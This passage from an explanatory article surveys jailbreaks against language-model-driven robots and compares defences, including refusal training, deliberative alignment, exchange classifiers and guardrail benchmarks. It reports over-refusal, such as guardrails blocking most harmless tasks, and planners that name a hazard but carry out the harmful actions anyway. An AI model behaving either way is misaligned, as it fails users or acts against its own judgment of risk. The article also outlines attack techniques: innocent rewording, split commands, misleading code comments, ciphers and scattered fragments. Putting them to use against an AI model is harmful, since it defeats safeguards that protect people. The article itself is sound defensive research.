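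Caution can also leave harmless tasks unfinished. The two GPT models were among the safest in *SayDo*, but they failed to finish 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks when controlling a robot. The simulator caused some of these failures. Li and Zhao cite a study in which software agents with added defences failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended model.

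The regular use of code also gives developers an advantage. Attackers can keep inventing ciphers, but a robot has a known interface, so its developers know the format in which to collect examples, even though they can't list every combination of commands.

The other difference is factor E, the need for a plan that works, which Huang and colleagues call policy executability in their robotics survey. GPT-6 Astra tried to carry out the dangerous instruction in all 15 of Grover's trials but succeeded in only four. In the other 11, the arm or the model's control of it failed. Sun and Zhang observed no refusals in their tests of three OpenAI models. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra caused the intended harm in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, and it tried and failed in the rest. The study shows that a more capable planner can be more dangerous without being any less likely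 to refuse. Because the study had no chat version, we can't tell from it whether switching from chat to robot control removed refusals.

Coding agents that repair their own programs will probably reduce this protection further. One system in the survey by Li and colleagues raised its average success rate on a set of robot tasks from 14% to 62% with tools for tracing failures, testing repairs and reusing earlier solutions. Chatbot-style attacks on robots often failed because the model invented a function name, a bug that such an agent can easily fix.

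A disguise can also make a harmful plan less likely to work. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) broke harmful commands into ordinary-looking actions and then inserted random, irrelevant ones. More of the sequences passed a safety check, but fewer of those had the intended effect. A robot physically carries out the inserted actions along with the rest, whereas a cipher doesn't interfere with a text request once the model has decoded it correctly.

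### Hard cases

A comment in a program can state the harm while the commands look harmless. In one of RoboPAIR's successful attacks, the robot dog's model wrote two commands, to walk forward and to sit down, and labelled the second as delivering a bomb. The interpreter skipped the comment and the dog moved. The restatement should include the comment because the model had that information. A refusal would then show that the model had enough information to refuse, but not that code was responsible, since the prompt also presented the task as a film scene. Comments can also be false. A sweep labelled "dust the shelf" still breaks the vase, and a robot may not be carrying a bomb even if a comment says it is.

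A harmful plan split over several commands is harder to classify. Robey and colleagues describe a covert surveillance task in which the robot dog steps back, lies down, takes a picture and reports any people in it. No single action is unusual. If the model receives the whole sequence, the tester can restate it as one paragraph, which may make the purpose apparent. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this. Splitting the commands got many more of them past Llama-3.1-8B, but a safety check that reasoned about the sequence still caught some, apparently by relating the actions to one another.

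The result changes if each command arrives in a new conversation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests software agents this way, giving them a harmful task either whole or as separate harmless subtasks. It clears the history between subtasks, so only changes in the environment connect them. Similarly, a user might ask the arm to slide the vase to the edge of the shelf, and later ask it to wipe that shelf from right to left. A plain restatement of the second request would not include the first. The model would need a record of its earlier action, or would have to notice that the vase was now about to fall.

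Stored programs create a similar problem. The systems in Li and colleagues' survey save working functions in libraries for later use. A function that performs the sweep could be saved as `clear_left_side()`, and a later request might contain only that name. If the model can read the function's body and see the shelf, it has the facts it needs to predict the fall, but if it sees only the name, it lacks information that is still stored elsewhere in the system.

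The user may also add a false fact instead of hiding a true one, for example by claiming to own the vase. Restating the request would then preserve the lie, and a model that believed it could reasonably comply. Simple insistence, by contrast, adds no information about the hazard. When a model in *SayDo* declined, the operator replied with up to three fixed messages of this kind, which led to the harmful action in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when the model was controlling a robot step by step.

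## Which remedies from text models help with actions

Chatbot developers have responded to disguised requests by adding refusal examples in new formats, training models to reason about safety rules before they answer, and placing separate checks around the model. Robot researchers have tried versions of all three. A disguise can hide a request's wording, type of task or purpose, and a remedy that reveals one may not reveal the others.

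### Refusal examples made of movements

Adding training examples makes sense when the model understands the disguised request but has not learned to refuse it in that format. Shayegani and colleagues relied on this when they trained on coordinates. *HazardArena* extends the idea to vision-language-action models.

The team built pairs of simulated tasks that require the same motion but differ in danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They first fine-tuned four models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten harmless tasks. As the models improved at these tasks, they also improved at the dangerous versions, which were not in their training data. By the end, π0, the most capable of the four, completed 47% of the harmless insertion tasks and 44% of the matching ones that used a power socket.

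The team then trained two of the models on an equal mix of harmless demonstrations and automatically generated refusals. In each refusal, the arm begins the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its resting position before it can do harm. For the vase, it might reach towards the shelf and then withdraw.

| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous tasks nearly or fully completed |
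|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Harmless only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Harmless only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

The last column counts every run in which the arm or the object reached the position just before the harm, even if the arm then dropped the object. Without this measure, a failed attempt could be mistaken for a refusal, because these models fail most of the harmless tasks too. Runs that reached this position fell as sharply as runs that completed the harm, while success on harmless tasks held steady, so the models had learned to refrain from harmful actions.

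The result also held on a real robot arm. With 100 trials per instruction, π0's average completion rate on five dangerous tasks was 39.6% after training only on harmless tasks and 0.4% after training that included refusals. Its completion rate on harmless tasks was about the same in both cases, at 46.0% and 47.4% respectively.

It is unknown whether this protects against reworded tasks. *HazardArena* reports no test with reworded commands and does not mention holding out any dangerous instructions from the refusal training, so the models may have been trained to retreat on the same instructions used in the test. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of safe and unsafe tasks with nearly identical instructions and scenes, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. *HazardArena* concludes that the training can teach surface patterns instead of an understanding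 of the risk. The real arm did better on the baby task, where dangerous handovers (to a soft mannequin) fell from 82% to 0%.

Dangerous commands in innocent wording are likely to cause trouble because half of the training data teaches the model to carry out a motion when the instruction sounds harmless. A model that had learned to retreat from "push my neighbour's vase off the shelf" might well obey "sweep the left end of the shelf clear", which resembles those harmless instructions. A test would need dangerous commands in wording absent from the training data, and equally unfamiliar harmless ones to check that the model was not retreating from everything new.

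### Reasoning about safety rules first

A model that reasons before it answers can decode some disguised requests on its own. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how o-series models such as o1 learned the safety rules they reason about. The developers put the relevant rules in the prompt of a model with no safety training and collect answers whose reasoning refers to those rules. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so it must learn both the rules and how to apply them. The grader in reinforcement learning also has access to the rules.

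Applying a rule should depend less on a request's format than imitating refusals does. A rule against damaging other people's property applies whether someone makes the request in prose, in a cipher or through a function name, provided the model interprets the request correctly.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request in ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 often could not follow in Wei and colleagues' tests. The prompt told o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, which identified it as a request for help hiding payments from the police and included a note that the user was trying to trick the model. o1 then refused. In the earlier formula, R was high and C was low.

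This is a single example, chosen by the developer. The announcement also reports "strong generalization" to situations unlike the training data, but it gives no figures for encoded or non-English requests left out of training. Those figures would show whether the rules carry over to a new format or whether the training simply covered more formats.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a model can reason well about safety without losing its older tendencies. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's activations at the start of its reasoning strongly indicate whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often has little influence on the decision. A ciphered request might be an exception, because the model may have to decode the text before it can identify the request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models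 trained with deliberative alignment to the base model, and proposes a sampling method that makes their answers safer.

A model's resistance to attacks in English is a poor guide to its resistance in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translating HarmBench requests raised the attack success rate on Olmo, an open model, from 0% to 13.7%, whereas Llama was most vulnerable in English. It also reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, refused 32% to 45% of harmless prompts. A low attack success rate in a new language or format could therefore result from a tendency to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones.

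When a robot does something unsafe, the model controlling it has often already recognised the danger. In most of the unsafe episodes in *SayDo*, the model mentioned the hazard before it acted. More reasoning may not have helped in those episodes, because the model's actions did not follow from the reasoning it had already done. OpenAI's method might address this if the grader scored the commands sent to the robot and their effects, and gave no credit for a well-argued objection accompanied by a full list of actions. Reasoning also cannot recover information missing from the input. For example, if a user dictates a sweep to an arm with no camera, reasoning cannot reveal the vase in its path.

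Reasoning also takes time. On *HazardArena*'s real arm, π0 chose its movements twice a second, too often to write out its reasoning before each one. A planner could reason once about the whole task, but it would miss dangers that appear later. Wang (2026), in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, trains language models to reach a safe conclusion in a single pass, without writing any reasoning, and reports attack success rates 43% lower than those of strong existing defences. That speed would suit a robot, but it may mean giving up the written translation into plain English that seems to have defeated Rivasseau's ciphers.

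### Judging the request and the answer together

A separate check can help when the model itself is unreliable, but it needs enough context. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were named after the written list of permitted and forbidden content on which their training data was based. One model screened prompts and another screened replies, but neither checked the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this gap.

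One kind of attack scatters pieces of a request through a longer text. In the paper's example, several functions in a codebase each return a fragment of a sentence, and the prompt asks the model to join the fragments and answer with unusual spacing. The prompt looks like ordinary programming to the check on inputs, and the spacing helps the answer get past the check on outputs. The other kind of attack disguises the answer. Attackers had the model call chemicals "food flavorings" or reply in riddles whose meaning depended on the prompt. A check of the reply alone could not determine which chemicals the "flavorings" stood for.

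These disguises can make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and obscured the answer. The loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less. Huang and colleagues' irrelevant actions had a similar drawback in robot attacks.

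Anthropic replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and then the reply as the model writes it, so that it always judges the reply in context. To compare the systems, the company paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

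| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the systems were equally easy to break. The evidence is stronger when all three newer systems, which judge the whole exchange, are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. But that estimate assumes the queries are independent, and they are not when a tester keeps refining one idea. The systems also protected different Claude models.

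Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage version had also passed that test, but experts working outside the bounty programme later broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

The final system uses little computation because its first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's own activations. When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second model, a classifier, and the system combines the two scores as z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier). The combined score works better than either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computation of the original exchange classifier.

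A probe that adds almost no delay would be attractive for a robot planner. It might work there, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. But it would need training on plans and function calls. A list of forbidden topics that works for weapons also would not cover the many ways a robot arm can break or spill something.

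### The command, the plan and the scene

The robot equivalent of reading the whole exchange is judging the plan together with the command and the scene. Suppose the command is "Sweep the left end of the shelf clear", the plan is a 30 cm movement to the left, and the camera shows a vase on a shelf. None of these is alarming on its own, but a check that uses all three can predict that the vase will fall.

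A robot's actions have to be checked earlier than a text model's output. A text classifier can prevent most of the harm by cutting off a reply halfway, but a robot stopped halfway through a sweeping motion may already have knocked over a vase.

*HazardArena* tested a judge of roughly this kind. The judge, a general vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-32B), received the instruction, one camera image and a short label for the planned interaction, such as "pour" or "insert". It caught 83.3% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the harmless ones. Without the image, it caught 91.6% of the dangerous tasks but wrongly flagged 25.0% of the harmless ones. With only the image, it caught 24.2% of the dangerous tasks.

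Given both the image and the text, the judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards. When a task involved throwing away valuables, it rated the risk at 0.1 out of 1 and allowed the task. Such a judge would probably let the arm push the vase off the shelf even if the command named the vase, because it underrates property damage even when it can identify the object.

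*BadRobot* proposes a narrower test, a consistency check that compares what a planner says with what it is about to do. This suits cases where the planner apologizes but still lists harmful actions. The check works only if the planner has noticed the harm and its reply shows this. An innocently worded request can therefore defeat it, because a planner that sees nothing wrong will agree to the task and produce a matching plan. The GAP results suggest that such a check might miss many harmful actions, because most of the forbidden tool calls came without a refusal. The check also can't be used on a planner like ProgPrompt, which has no spoken reply to compare with its plan.

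### Guardrails against robot jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot against five kinds of jailbreak. They recorded how often each guardrail failed to intervene (the bypass rate) and how often the intended harm occurred in the simulator. One guardrail, the vision version of Llama Guard 3, checked either the user's instruction or the finished plan. The table gives the text-only results with GPT-4o as the planner.

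| | Innocent wording | Role-play | Demand for action steps | POEX | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, instruction checked | 67% | 38% | 24% | 56% | 15% |
| Bypass rate, plan checked | 48% | 44% | 46% | 44% | 41% |
| Harm, no guardrail | 32% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 50% |
| Harm, instruction checked | 25% | 21% | 12% | 33% | 10% |
| Harm, plan checked | 15% | 24% | 21% | 23% | 23% |

The instruction check missed 67% of the harmful commands that were worded innocently, but only 24% of the ones that demanded action steps. Innocent wording removes the evidence of harm from the instruction, while a demand for action steps leaves the harmful command readable and adds a suspicious sentence to it.

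The plan check's bypass rate stayed between 41% and 48% across all the attacks. This makes sense if the attacks all lead to similar plans, since a checker that reads only the plan never sees the disguise. The plan check caught some of the harm that innocent wording had hidden, and cut the harm from 32% to 15%, compared with 25% for the instruction check. But it did worse than the instruction check when the command was openly harmful, because it is harder to infer the purpose from a list of ordinary actions than from the command.

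The two checks thus have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. If their errors were independent, an attack would get past both about a third of the time with innocent wording (0.67 × 0.48) and 11% of the time with the demand for action steps (0.24 × 0.46). The true figures would probably be higher, because some tasks are hard to recognise in either form. A single judge that read the command and plan together might do better, because it could detect when a bland command leads to an odd plan.

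Among the other guardrails, EMBGuard is a model fine-tuned to recognise hazards for robots, and MADRA has several language-model agents debate the instruction. RoboGuard, by the same five researchers as RoboPAIR, turns general safety rules into formal constraints for the current scene and tests the plan against them. If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard sends it back to the planner to try again. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules just before the robot performs it. RoboSafe has a language model reason about each action and check it against the state of the simulator.

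The table shows averages over the five attacks, again with GPT-4o as the planner and text as the only input. The false-alarm figures for EMBGuard, MADRA and RoboGuard come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Time is measured on harmless tasks, relative to the same robot without a guardrail.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Harm | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
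| None | – | – | 48% | – | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 40% | 20% | 3% | About 1 |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 44% | 21% | 22% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33% | 20% | 18% | About 1 |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22% | 13% | 6% | 2.7 |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82% | 24% | 3% | 2.8 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80% | 36% | 3% | 1.0 |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7% | 6% | 91% | 4.5 |

RoboSafe barely distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones. It intervened in 93% of the attacks, which makes it look by far the safest, but also in 91% of the harmless tasks. With RoboSafe, the robot completed only 11% of its harmless tasks, down from 65% without a guardrail. This is the physical version of the over-refusal that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in Llama.

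RoboGuard had a bypass rate of 82.05%, but only 23.85% of attacks caused harm, compared with 48% without a guardrail. Wang and colleagues attribute this reduction to RoboGuard's requests for a new plan, and the figures support that explanation. RoboGuard counted as intervening in about 18% of attacks. Even if all of these would otherwise have caused harm, blocking them would have lowered the harm rate only to about 30%. The rest of the reduction must have come mostly from attacks that the benchmark counted as bypasses, presumably because the planner revised its plan and the robot carried on. The bypass rate therefore understates the benefit of guardrails that correct a plan instead of stopping the robot. For the vase, a corrected plan might clear the books and leave the vase alone, which is more useful than a refusal.

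Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the camera image as well as the text made them miss more attacks. Llama Guard's bypass rate rose from 44% to 66% when it checked plans and from 40% to 54% when it checked instructions. False alarms also fell, from 22% to 12% for the plan check. *HazardArena*'s judge likewise caught fewer hazards and raised fewer false alarms when it received an image. The image may have made these judges more lenient without making them less able to tell danger from safety, so the extra misses may not count against judging the command together with the scene. To find out, researchers would have to adjust the versions with and without images to the same false-alarm rate and then compare their miss rates.

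The choice of test tasks also matters here. The benchmark's attacks started from instructions that described the dangerous act in detail, so the text often contained evidence of the danger already, and a picture of a tidy kitchen could only weaken it. With a dictated sweep, the picture may be the only evidence.

Delay depends mainly on how many times a guardrail calls a language model. Llama Guard and EMBGuard added between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task, RoboGuard 7.6, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, but they missed four in five attacks. The stage of the check also matters, because a check on the instruction can stop a dangerous task almost at once, while a check on the plan has to wait for the planner to finish. A check on each action can use the most information about the scene, but the robot may already have carried out part of the plan by the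 time the check intervenes.
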